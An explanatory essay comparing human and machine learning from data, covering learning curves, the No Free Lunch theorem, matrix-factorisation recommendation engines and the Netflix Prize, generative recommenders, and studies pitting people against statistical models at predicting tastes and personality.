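# Comparing human and machine intelligence, and what "smarter than humans at learning from data" means

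## What learning from data is, and four ways to be better at it

Comparisons of human and machine intelligence measure people and machines on abilities they share, such as recognising faces, forecasting sales or playing a game. One of these abilities is learning from data, which means using examples to get better at cases the learner has not met before. People who say machines are already smarter than humans at this usually have in mind systems such as recommendation engines, which shops and streaming services use to choose what to show each customer, based on the recorded choices of millions of people. Sceptics often point to a toddler who hears the word "dog" a few times and then applies it correctly to a dog of another breed. Both can be right, because "smarter at learning" can mean learning from more data, becoming more accurate, needing fewer examples, or being able to learn more kinds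 of task.

Psychologists were plotting human learning long before there were machines to compare it with. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus counted the repetitions it took to memorise strings of meaningless syllables. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that each doubling of an aircraft factory's total output cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) follows the same kind of curve from this early work to present-day neural networks. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) points out an important difference in what is tested. Ebbinghaus's subject had to recite exactly the syllables he had studied, whereas researchers judge a learning machine on material that is new to it.

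### Examples, a fitted rule and a held-out test

A spam filter learns from examples, which are old emails labeled spam or not spam. Its rule gives every word a score, adds up the scores in a message and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. The scores are the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function assigns a number to each verdict, say 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and training searches for the scores with the lowest average loss on the old emails. Novikov takes "learning" to mean, formally, picking from a class of possible rules the one that does best on the examples, in the expectation that it will also do well on new cases. A neural network fits the same description, with a much richer class of rules and between a million and a trillion parameters.

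A filter that does well on old emails can still fail on new ones. One that stored every old email with its label would make no mistakes on those emails but would be useless on tomorrow's. Statisticians call this overfitting. To detect it, they keep some of the labelled emails out of the search for parameters and judge the filter by its error on these held-out emails.

Some of that error is noise that no rule could remove. Novikov splits the rest into two parts. The approximation error comes from using a class of rules that is too limited. For example, a filter that scores words one at a time cannot tell "free money" from "free on Tuesday?", even with another million emails to learn from. The estimation error comes from having too few examples, and it shrinks as examples accumulate.

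### Why every learner needs a prior

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) contains a small puzzle. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number from 0 to 18. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What does it turn 0 into?

Most people will answer 0. But 19^16 rules, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations, and they divide evenly among the possible answers, with 19^15 rules for each answer from 0 to 18. One of them is x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with the result wrapped round like the hours on a nineteen-hour clock. This rule turns 0 into 9. A learner with no preference among rules therefore has a one in nineteen chance of being right about 0, and observing more of the other numbers would not improve that chance.

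The learner's prior breaks the tie. The prior is whatever the learner brings to a task before it has any examples of it, whether built in or learned earlier. The general result is called the No Free Lunch theorem. In the version that *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) attributes to David Wolpert, every learner averages exactly 50% on unseen cases across all possible yes-or-no problems.

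One objection to the theorem is that nobody faces all possible problems. The 2023 paper argues that the problems people care about share much structure, and that the built-in preferences of neural networks suit that structure well. This seems right, and it is consistent with the theorem. Wolpert's later essay, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), expresses a learner's performance as an inner product, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers line up. Roughly, one list describes which rules the learner favours, and the other describes which rules the world tends to contain. Calling one learner better than another therefore always means that it is better for some range of tasks.

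Experience can't supply the whole prior either. Past problems may teach a learner what to expect of the next one, but learning from them is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to it, so the learner's first preference has to come from somewhere other than data.

The number game, a standard psychological task, shows how a prior affects inference. Participants see one or more numbers from a hidden set between 1 and 100 and judge which other numbers belong to it. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) models this judgement with Bayes' rule. The credibility of each candidate set is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of drawing the examples from it. The second probability is higher for smaller sets that contain the examples. There are fifty even numbers up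 to 100 and only seven powers of two, so the examples 2 and 8 favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of (50/7)², about 51, before accounting for the prior.

After seeing a single number, people in the published data included other numbers in the set, some close to it and some related to it by a rule, such as other multiples of five. OpenAI's o1-mini mostly included only the number it was given. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the Bayesian model's answers were 0.36 away from people's, and o1-mini's were 0.56 away, though this gap mostly disappeared after four examples. Much newer models have since replaced o1-mini, so the result is better evidence of how a prior helps people than of what current machines lack.

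### Four meanings of "better"

*Throughput* is how much data a learner can process in a given time. A phone that sorts ten thousand photographs overnight has far higher throughput than its owner. *Final accuracy* is how well a learner performs once it has all the data it can use. If two wine tasters are at the end of long careers, one who names the grape correctly nine times in ten has higher final accuracy than one who does so seven times in ten. *Sample efficiency* is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A card player who grasps a new game after three hands is more sample-efficient than one who needs the whole evening. *Breadth* is the range of tasks that one learner can do or learn to do. A plumber who also keeps the accounts and is learning Portuguese has fairly broad abilities.

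Being better in one of these ways doesn't imply being better in any of the others. A phone's fingerprint reader learns its owner's finger from a dozen or so touches but can learn nothing else, so it has sample efficiency without breadth. Large language models have breadth without sample efficiency. They translate, write code and answer medical questions, but only after training on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime. A computer can fit a straight line to a billion points before a person has plotted twenty, but if the true relation is a curve, the line will still be wrong. The better wine taster is accurate but slow. A fraud detector can be fast and accurate, yet need millions of past payments to learn from and do only one job. A six-year-old learns a huge variety of things from few examples, but slowly and with many mistakes.

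People most often confuse throughput with sample efficiency, because "learns fast" can describe either. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself and learns in much less time than human champions do. The book also lists sample efficiency among the main open challenges, because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method behind AlphaZero, needs a very large number of samples, in this case games, for each new task.

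### When the curves cross

Suppose a person and a machine both learn from photographs to tell two similar kinds of moth apart. The person's error rate stays at 15% from the hundredth photograph on. The machine's error rate after n photographs is n^(−0.3). These figures are invented.

| Photographs | Person's error | Machine's error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 25% |
| 560 | 15% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 13% |
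| 10,000 | 15% | 6.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 15% | 1.6% |

The curves cross where n^(−0.3) = 0.15, at about 560 photographs. If the moths are rare and only 200 photographs exist, the machine's error is about 20% and the person is the better learner, however fast the machine can process photographs. If a million exist, the machine is easily the better learner. A person could not study that many anyway, because at ten seconds a photograph it would take 116 days without sleep.

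Sample efficiency also depends on the target error rate. The person needs 100 photographs to reach 15% error, while the machine needs 560. The machine needs about 2,150 to reach 10%, a level the person never reaches.

The machine's type of curve is a power law, with steeply diminishing returns. With an exponent of −0.3, halving the error takes about ten times as many examples. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found power laws in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, with exponents that Viering and Loog give as −0.07 to −0.35. So −0.3 is realistic but towards the favourable end. At −0.07, halving the error would take some 20,000 times as many examples, and the moth curves would cross at nearly 600 billion photographs. Viering and Loog also warn that the deep-learning studies mostly did not test rival formulas, and they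 consider the power law only a good candidate.

Learning curves often cross in real data, at least when one machine is compared with another. Viering and Loog report a comparison of logistic regression, which weighs features and adds them up, with decision trees, which ask chains of yes-or-no questions. The curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression, the simpler method, ahead on small samples and the trees ahead on large ones. In another comparison of two methods, the curves crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. A simple class of rules works like a strong prior, which helps when examples are scarce but limits how well the learner can do once they are plentiful. No single score can show this pattern. Even the area under the curve can be the same for two learners when one is better on small samples and the other on large ones.

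More data does not always help. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, trained a range of standard methods on 265 datasets, mostly small tables of numbers, and found that about 14% of the learning curves departed significantly from the expected shape. The error rose at some point as examples were added, or the gains from adding examples did not shrink smoothly.

Novikov's model gives another reason for caution in judging a learner by its curve. He imagines a learner that masters each situation the first time it comes up and never forgets it. Its remaining error is the chance that the next situation is new. If K situations are equally common, that chance after n examples is about e^(−n/K), which falls exponentially. If a few situations are common and most are rare, with the k-th most common having a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+β)), the chance falls as n^(−β/(1+β)), a power law.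 (An exponent of −0.3 corresponds to a β of about 0.43.) Only the environment differs between the two cases, so Novikov concludes that the shape of a curve chiefly reflects the task. His point holds for comparisons in which people and machines learn from different material. But, as he acknowledges, his model leaves out generalisation and transfer (using what was learned on one task to do or learn another), which is where a good prior would show.

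### Narrow and general, knowing and learning

A narrow system performs one kind of task, however well, and needs rebuilding or retraining to do others. A general system can do, or learn to do, a wide range of tasks. The usual example of a narrow system is AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go. Morris and colleagues have proposed a grid of "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) that rates performance and breadth separately. Its performance levels include "competent", better than half of people, and go up to "superhuman", better than all of them. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) observes that AlphaGo is superhuman at Go on this grid but not even competent at anything else. The grid's general column, as quoted in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), includes "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills",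 so a system that could do many things but not learn new ones would fall short of it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as a yes-or-no property. They prefer the five degrees set out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the highest of which covers the whole range of human cognitive tasks. They have a point, because a language model that drafts contracts and debugs software is not narrow in the way AlphaGo is, but it may still be far from the highest degree. "Narrow" and "general" are therefore best treated as two ends of a scale.

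An ordinary test score reflects both what a system knows and how well it learns. A retired pharmacist knows more about drugs than a first-year student, but the student may learn faster. The gap between knowledge and learning ability can be wider in computers, because knowledge can be copied. Writing for Edge in 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed as one advantage of machines that each new copy can start with everything its predecessors had accumulated. Such a copy may know a great deal without having learned any of it. Measuring learning requires comparing performance before and after a stated number of examples, and even then earlier knowledge affects the result through the prior. For example, Spanish speakers learn Italian faster than Japanese speakers do because they already know a similar language, not because they are better at learning languages.

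Bostrom later distinguished three advantages of this kind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and does best on jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The first two are largely matters of throughput, but they differ on jobs that do not divide. In the guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner. The third form combines final accuracy, sample efficiency and breadth, so it is too coarse for questions about learning. Bostrom also thought that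 each form could eventually be used to reach the other two. The moth example is a modest case of this, since higher throughput improves accuracy as long as more photographs are available.

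## How a recommendation engine learns, and what it cannot do

Recommendation engines are a good test of the claim that machines learn from data better than people do, because they learn from far more customer records than anyone could read, yet their method is simple enough to follow by hand. The best-known records came from Netflix, which in 2006 rented DVDs by post and asked customers to rate films from one to five stars. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains the family of methods that the leading teams in the Netflix Prize competition found most successful on these ratings.

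### From a mostly empty table to a prediction

A film recommendation engine's data can be laid out as a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film. A cell holds a rating if that customer rated that film. Netflix's table had 480,189 customers and 17,770 films (Koren, 2009, *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*), which makes about 8.5 billion cells, some 99% of them empty. The engine must predict the missing ratings without any information about plots, actors or genres.

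Some customers rate harshly and some films please nearly everyone, so part of any rating has little to do with how well the film suits the customer. Koren and colleagues therefore start from the overall mean rating and add a bias for the customer and another for the film. In their example, the mean is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more, and a critical viewer called Joe tends to give 0.3 less, so the first estimate of Joe's rating is 3.9.

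Matrix factorisation then adds a term for taste. It gives every film a vector, a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, each measuring how much of some quality the film has. Every customer gets a vector of the same length, measuring how much that customer likes each quality. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives their dot product, which is large when the film has what the customer likes. The full prediction is

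predicted rating = μ + b_u + b_i + p·q

where μ is the overall mean, b_u and b_i are the biases of the user and the item, p is the user's vector and q is the item's.

Training finds whatever numbers predict the ratings best, without anyone choosing what qualities they represent, and people interpret them afterwards if they can. When Koren and colleagues plotted Netflix films by their first two numbers, one axis ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, and the other from formulaic mainstream films to quirky independent ones. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* appeared next to each other on the plot, and the third number was needed to separate them.

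### One step of learning

Training searches for the biases and vectors with the lowest loss. For each known rating r, the loss is

(r − μ − b_u − b_i − p·q)² + λ(|p|² + |q|² + b_u² + b_i²)

and the engine adds this up over all the filled cells. The first part is the squared error, so missing by two stars costs four times as much as missing by one. The second part is a penalty on large values, where |p|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in p, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Without it, a customer with only three ratings could end up with an extreme vector that overfits them. The penalty works as a prior, in effect an assumption that customers and films are unremarkable until the ratings show otherwise.

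The usual way to lower the loss is stochastic gradient descent, which Simon Funk popularised for this problem in 2006. The engine takes one known rating, predicts it, and calculates the error e, the true rating minus the prediction. It then moves both vectors slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

q ← q + γ(e·p − λq)

p ← p + γ(e·q − λp)

The learning rate γ sets the size of the step. Suppose the mean is 3.5, the biases are +0.2 and −0.1, the customer's vector is (1.0, 0.5) and the film's is (0.8, −0.4). The dot product is 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.6, so the prediction is 3.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 4.2. The customer actually gave the film 5, which makes e = 0.8. With γ = 0.1, λ = 0.02 and the biases held fixed, one step does this:

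| | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, first number | 0.8 | 0.1 × (0.8 × 1.0 − 0.02 × 0.8) = +0.078 | 0.878 |
| Film, second number | −0.4 | 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.4) = +0.041 | −0.359 |
| Customer, first number | 1.0 | 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.8 − 0.02 × 1.0) = +0.062 | 1.062 |
| Customer, second number | 0.5 | 0.1 × (−0.8 × 0.4 − 0.02 × 0.5) = −0.033 | 0.467 |

The new dot product is about 0.765 and the new prediction about 4.37. The step closes only a fifth of the gap, which is sensible because the same film vector must also fit the ratings of everyone else who rated the film. Koren trained one of his simpler models with 30 passes through the data, or about three billion steps.

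Changing the film's vector also changes the predictions for every other customer, which is how one person's ratings affect another's recommendations. Koren and colleagues describe a second training procedure that holds all the film vectors fixed while it solves for the customers' vectors, then does the reverse. With the film vectors fixed, learning about one more customer means finding only a few dozen numbers, so the engine can learn a lot from a handful of ratings. Its sample efficiency is hard to judge, because an engine that works out someone's taste from ten ratings is relying on film vectors learned from 100 million ratings by other people.

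### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to beat its own system, Cinematch, by 10%. According to Koren and colleagues, Netflix released more than 100 million ratings and held back about 3 million for the teams to predict. They report that over 48,000 teams from 182 countries downloaded the data. Netflix scored the predictions by their root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. Cinematch scored 0.9514 on the part of the held-back ratings that Netflix used for its public leaderboard, and the target was 0.8563, just under a tenth of a star lower.

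Progress slowed quickly. Koren, Bell and Volinsky's team had improved on Cinematch by 8.43% after the first year and, together with another team, by 9.46% after the second. Getting past 10% took most of a third year, another merger and a blend of well over 100 sets of predictions. The merged team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, won in 2009. According to Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009), a rival alliance of dozens of teams got the same final score but submitted its entry 24 minutes later.

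Koren also measured how accurate an engine could be without a taste term. A model made only of biases, which he allowed to drift over time, had an error of 0.9555, almost as low as Cinematch's. When he added the number of films a customer had rated on the same day, the error fell to 0.9278, clearly lower than Cinematch's. But as he points out, no such model can personalise recommendations. The simplest one, the mean plus two biases, ranks the films in the same order for everyone. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that an engine is good at choosing films for a particular person.

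Netflix made limited use of the result. It tested some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort, according to an explanation reprinted in FlowingData's *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012). Netflix did put some algorithms from the contest into service, and *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that the company still used them to predict ratings. By then, though, it was streaming video and had found better ways to help people choose than looking for a high predicted rating.

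### Asking the neighbours

An older method, called nearest-neighbour, does not use vectors. To predict whether Joe will like a film, it finds customers whose past ratings resemble his and averages their ratings of that film. Another version finds films that tend to get similar ratings to that one from the same people, and bases its prediction on Joe's own ratings of those films. Koren and colleagues found matrix factorisation more accurate on the Netflix data, but nearest-neighbour methods are easier to compare with what people do.

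*Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017) compares the ways people learn from each other's tastes with recommendation algorithms. Copying the one person whose taste is closest to yours, which the paper calls the doppelgänger strategy, is a nearest-neighbour algorithm with one neighbour. Averaging the opinions of a few similar people, a "clique", is the same algorithm with several neighbours, and following the whole crowd includes everyone.

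In one example, Sofia is choosing between *Batman* and *Fantastic Four*, which five of her friends have seen. Bob gave three other films exactly the same ratings as she did, and he prefers *Fantastic Four*, 2.5 to 2, so she would watch that if she copied him. But the five friends' average ratings favor *Batman*, 3.2 to 2.6, as do those of a clique of Bob and Linda, 3.5 to 2.75. Which advice is better depends on whether Sofia and Bob's agreement about three films reflects shared taste or coincidence.

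To find out how much shared experience it takes, Analytis and colleagues simulated these strategies on the ratings that 14,000 people had given to 100 jokes. They put people in groups of 250, roughly the number of stable relationships a person can maintain, and used between 5 and 75 jokes to estimate who was similar to whom. Each strategy then predicted which of two other jokes a person would find funnier. With 5 jokes, strategies that averaged broadly did best for more than four-fifths of people. Averaging a clique of ten, or weighting everyone by similarity, predicted better than averaging the whole crowd only after about 15 jokes. With 75 jokes, the broad strategies were best for just 10% of people.

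These learning curves cross, as those of simple and complex methods do. The strong prior here is the assumption that everyone has much the same taste. That assumption never hurts for people with thoroughly mainstream tastes, but following the crowd did worse than chance for people whose tastes run against the majority's.

The simulation shows that a person with a few well-chosen friends can apply the same principle as an engine, but not that people actually use these strategies or use them well. The engine's advantage is that it can compare Joe with half a million strangers, while he can compare himself with perhaps a couple of hundred acquaintances. To find out whether that makes it a better judge of his taste than his friends are, we would need to test them against each other directly.

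### Where the engine breaks

A film released today has an empty column. Its bias and vector are still at their starting values, at or near zero, because no one has rated it. The engine therefore predicts roughly the mean plus the customer's bias, as it does for every other new film. A similar problem arises with a new customer, whose row is empty. Engineers call this the cold-start problem.

The first few ratings of a film change the engine's estimate only slightly. One of Koren's formulas for a film's bias adds up how far the film's ratings lie above or below the overall mean, then divides by the number of ratings plus 25. If the mean is 3.5, a single five-star rating gives the film a bias of 1.5/26, or 0.06 of a star. A hundred five-star ratings give it 150/125, or 1.2 stars. Discounting early ratings is right on average, but it means the engine underrates an excellent new film until many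 people have rated it.

An engine can recommend new items by using information from outside the table. Koren and colleagues describe how trained analysts at the radio service Pandora scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics, so that the service could recommend a song nobody had played yet. They consider this approach generally less accurate than learning from other customers' behaviour but better for new items. For new customers, an engine can fall back on the whole-crowd strategy of recommending what is popular. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt found that Netflix's main ranking algorithm worked better with "a pretty healthy dose" of popularity.

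Tastes also change. A fan of psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later, and a model that gives each customer one fixed vector averages the two periods together. Koren's models let a customer's numbers drift over time and gave each customer a separate adjustment for each day, because ratings from the same day tend to cluster around one value. The customer may have been in a good mood, or someone else in the household may have been rating. These adjustments improve predictions by removing temporary effects from past data, but Koren says they are not meant to predict future changes. To handle shifting moods and shared accounts, Netflix later filled the homepage with about 40 varied rows and let the viewer choose.

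Ratings are scarce, so most engines rely on clicks, purchases and viewing, which are a poor measure of what people want. Someone who buys a pram for a colleague does not want to see more prams. Koren and colleagues treat such behaviour as a crude sign that a person "probably likes the product", and give it more weight if it recurs, since a single event can have many causes. This reduces the noise, but it can't remove a consistent difference between what people do and what they would choose on reflection. If a person watches three episodes every night and regrets it each morning, the engine counts the repeated viewing as very strong evidence that they like the series.

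Which films people choose to rate can also mislead an engine. Koren suspected that people who rate many films in one sitting do so long after watching them, and mostly remember the ones they loved or hated. If so, the ratings are a biased sample of opinion, and counting how many a person gave per day improved his predictions partly because the count was a sign of that bias.

Finally, an engine is limited to what its table covers. Netflix members often search for a title that the service does not carry, or for a general idea such as French films. The ranking algorithms could not handle these searches alone, so Netflix built several more, one to match titles, another to predict which concept a few typed letters refer to, and a third to find videos for that concept. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that the ranking algorithms also differ in their models and input data, and that each needs its own training.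 Koren and colleagues rightly call learning from other customers' behaviour "domain free", because the same procedure works for songs, films or shoes, but an engine trained on film ratings cannot recommend shoes.

### Recommenders that predict the next action

Since 2024, engineers have increasingly built recommenders on the same principle as language models. A language model predicts the next token, the unit of text it reads, from the tokens before it, and a generative recommender predicts a customer's next action from the sequence of their past actions.

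*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built at Meta with 1.5 trillion parameters. Its input alternates between items and the customer's responses to them, such as a like, a skip or a share. To rank a video, the system predicts how the customer would respond to it. In online trials against the existing system, it improved the platform's metrics by 12.4%. Its quality also rose as a power law of training compute over a thousandfold range, whereas most earlier industrial recommenders had gained little from more compute. Zhai and colleagues estimate that the largest platforms have to handle a few orders of magnitude more tokens per day than a language model like GPT-3 processed in one to two months of training.

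This design partly handles changed tastes. The order of events is part of the input, so a recent run of crime dramas can count for more than last year's thrillers, and the system trains continuously as new behaviour arrives. Zhai and colleagues also simulated a changing catalogue, using artificial data in which new items keep appearing. A standard transformer, the network design behind most language models, put the right item in its top ten 4.4% of the time, while a version of their design did so 8.9% of the time. The system predicts likes and skips more accurately, but there is still a gap between what people do and what they want.

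New and rare items are harder to recommend. Many generative recommenders replace each item's arbitrary number with a short code, usually derived from its description, so that similar items share parts of their codes. The system can then immediately apply what it has learned about other tents to a new one. In *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps by comparing TIGER, a recommender that uses such codes, with SASRec, which gives each item a single number. They sorted the test cases by whether any customer in the training data had already gone directly from the same last item to the same next one. If one had, memory was enough to get the answer. Most other cases required combining patterns, such as inferring that A leads to C because A leads to B and B leads to C.

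TIGER outscored the other system on cases that required combining patterns in six of the seven datasets, by 59% on office products and 40% on sports goods. On cases that memory could solve, it scored lower in four datasets, by 41% on sports goods. Both systems scored very low on the cases that required combining patterns. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the right item near the top of the list, TIGER scored 0.018 on these cases in sports goods and the other system scored 0.013. On the sports goods cases that memory could solve, TIGER scored 0.17 and the other system 0.28. Both scored almost zero on the few cases that fit neither description, which can include items absent from the training data.

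Ding and colleagues also found that much of the apparent generalisation was memory for parts of codes. If the training data include customers going from one tent to one sleeping bag, they include a tent code followed by a sleeping-bag code, and another such pair partly repeats that pattern. This makes the generalisation less impressive but no less useful, since it is reasonable to expect items with a shared code to behave alike.

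Recommendation engines built on language models also tend to memorise. In *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation* (2026), a language model trained only to predict the next purchase ranked the right item in its top ten for 4.8% of sports customers. Training it also to name items that the same customers tend to buy raised this to 5.7%, and training it to name items with similar meanings raised it to 5.6%. The gains were proportionally larger for customers whose next purchase the model could not predict by repeating a pair of items from the training data.

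For rarely bought items, the new systems can be worse than simple counting. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail*, tested TIGER and MiniOneRec, a recommender built on a small language model, on the least popular 80% of items. Both systems compose an item's code one token at a time and keep only the 50 most promising codes at each stage. A rare item drops out early if the other items that share the start of its code are also unlikely. In 2,622 cases, a customer's next industrial or scientific product was a rare one. MiniOneRec had the right item among its 50 candidates in about 12% of these cases and in its top ten in under 4%. Across all their tests on rare items, the right item became a candidate between 5% and 12% of the time.

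Huang and colleagues then gave the systems 25 extra rare items that had often appeared in the same purchase histories as the customer's earlier choices. This added 98 to 159 correct items per test, but the systems ranked at most nine of them in the top ten. The results improved only when the researchers also adjusted the ranking using counts of how often items appeared together. The gain was 2.5 to 13.3 percentage points for rare items, with no loss of accuracy overall. Item-based nearest-neighbour engines have always used these counts. Larger models may do better than these fairly small ones, but for an item with few buyers, a direct record of who bought what still contains information that the learned codes lose.

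Huang and colleagues tested a recommender built on a language model that took a customer's history and returned the code of an item. Although the underlying model can read ordinary sentences, they did not test requests outside the table. Their search procedure accepts only codes that belong to items in the catalogue, so a customer who wants something the shop doesn't stock will still get a recommendation for something it does, however much the language model has learned from text.

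## When people and statistical models predict the same thing

Researchers have tested whether a recommendation engine can predict people's tastes better than their friends can. They have run similar tests of people against statistical models on personality, psychiatric diagnosis and other questions. The people and the models rarely have the same information, and much of the argument about the results concerns that difference.

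### Jokes

Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of recommendations*, tested whether people or statistical models are better at predicting which jokes a person will find funny. They chose jokes because people should have many advantages at this task. In one contest, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in a Valley News column (2016), the researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives. Each person rated 12 jokes, saw four of their partner's ratings, and predicted the other eight.

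The algorithm got the same four ratings. It knew nothing else about the partner, but it had learned from the ratings of 454 people how opinions of any four of the jokes relate to opinions of the rest. It predicted better than the friends and relatives did. (The 454 included the participants, so the contest is fair only if the algorithm ignores a person's own ratings when predicting them.)

*It's No Joke* (2020) gives results for 75 pairs of people, and 71% of these participants had known each other for more than five years. The algorithm correctly picked the jokes that people found funniest 61% of the time, slightly more often than the human judges, who did so 57% of the time. If each choice was between two jokes, guessing at random would score 50%, so neither did much better than chance.

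Yeomans and colleagues also found that people were reluctant to rely on the algorithm, partly because they thought a human recommender's reasoning was easier to understand. This reluctance could limit the algorithm's usefulness but doesn't affect its accuracy.

### Personality

The best-known comparison of this kind is about personality. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 Facebook users who had filled in a 100-item questionnaire measuring the "big five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A computer model learned from some volunteers how the pages they had "Liked" related to their scores, then predicted other volunteers' scores from their Likes. People who Liked Salvador Dalí, for example, tended to score higher on openness.

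The human judges were friends and relatives, who described the participant on a 10-item form. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, 17,622 participants had one judge and another 14,410 had two. Youyou and colleagues measured accuracy by the correlation between the judgments and the participants' own answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The computer reached 0.56 and the participants' Facebook friends 0.49. Squaring these figures shows that the computer accounted for about 31% of the variation in scores and the friends for about 24%.

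The computer's accuracy depended on how many Likes it had to work with, and the human judges' accuracy on how close they were to the person:

| Human judge | Judge's correlation with self-report | Likes the computer needed to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Work colleague | 0.27 | 10 |
| Friend | 0.45 | 70 |
| Family member | 0.50 | 150 |
| Spouse | 0.58 | 300 |

The average user had about 227 Likes, enough for the computer to beat a parent or sibling but not a husband or wife.

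A 10-item form measures personality only roughly, and it may have made the human judges look less accurate than they were. But their accuracy was close to the average in decades of earlier studies of how well people judge each other, so the form probably did not lower their scores much. Using a person's own answers as the truth is a more serious problem. If a man thinks he is easy-going and his sister knows he is not, her answer is scored as wrong.

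Youyou and colleagues therefore also tested how well each set of judgements predicted facts about people's lives, such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's judgements did better on all but one of 13 such outcomes, according to SBS's *Facebook 'likes' accurate predictors of personality traits, study shows*, and for some outcomes they did better than the person's own questionnaire. This only partly answers the objection, because a score computed from Likes may carry information about more than personality. Someone who Likes a politician's page has revealed their politics directly, and a model built on Likes can use that even when its output is labelled "openness".

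### Contests that people won, or partly won

In *Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends*, Sinha and Swearingen (2001) asked users to compare their friends' suggestions with those of six of the earliest commercial online recommenders, three for books and three for films. The friends' suggestions were consistently better, but they mostly reminded people of things they already meant to read or watch, while the systems often suggested something new. These systems are a quarter of a century old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

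A more informative comparison gave people and an algorithm the same data. In *Who predicts better?*, Krishnan, Narayanashetty and colleagues (2008) showed users of the film-rating site MovieLens strangers' profiles and asked them to predict the same ratings as the site's algorithm. The algorithm was more accurate on average, but people did better when predicting for users with unusual tastes. One would expect this, because such algorithms learn from the ratings of similar users, and someone with unusual tastes has few of those. A person can recognise what links a silent comedy to a Japanese ghost story without having met anyone who likes both.

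Professional editors have a different advantage in their knowledge of the news. *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (Kizielewicz, 2023) describes a trial at a German news site with more than 20 million visitors a month, which compared an algorithm's choice of stories with its editors' choice between December 2017 and May 2018. The algorithm used each reader's past behaviour on the site, while the editors had to make one selection for everyone. The algorithm got more clicks on average. The editors did better on days with more attention-grabbing news, and they beat the algorithm where it had little data about a reader. Experienced editors did better than inexperienced ones. The best combination of editors and algorithm brought up to 13% more clicks. The trial tested only one algorithm, but its results make sense, because past clicks contain little information about how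 readers will react to an event unlike any in the data.

Experts also did well in an experiment on a video-on-demand service, according to a summary by the business school ESCP. Herm-Stapelberg and Rothlauf randomly gave more than 6,000 users either experts' recommendations or the system's own. Those who got the experts' picks used the service more and came back more often. The experiment measured how the recommendations affected behaviour, which is not quite the same as how accurately they predicted taste.

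People did poorly in *Recommendation as Generalization* (Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths, 2020). Participants saw one to five songs from a hidden playlist and had to pick out the others from a list of 21. Seven of the songs were on the playlist, seven were from the same genre and seven were from other genres. A second version used books. The models had a database of about 100,000 playlists, or the ratings of about 50,000 readers, while the 87 participants had only their own knowledge of the music or books. Item-based nearest-neighbour recommendation and a Bayesian model from psychology, similar to the one for the number game, recovered the hidden items well. People and matrix factorisation did much worse.

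The participants scored low partly because of what counted as correct. If the hidden playlist contains three jazz standards and a heavy-metal song, choosing more jazz is sensible but counts as wrong. In a second experiment, Bourgin and colleagues asked people to judge sets of ten recommendations from the different models. For both music and books, people most often chose the Bayesian model's set as the best. This model also generalised most like people, choosing songs from the playlist most often, songs from the same genre less often and other songs rarely. When the judges rated items one at a time, however, they preferred the Bayesian model for music but nearest-neighbour recommendation for books.

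### Clinical and statistical prediction

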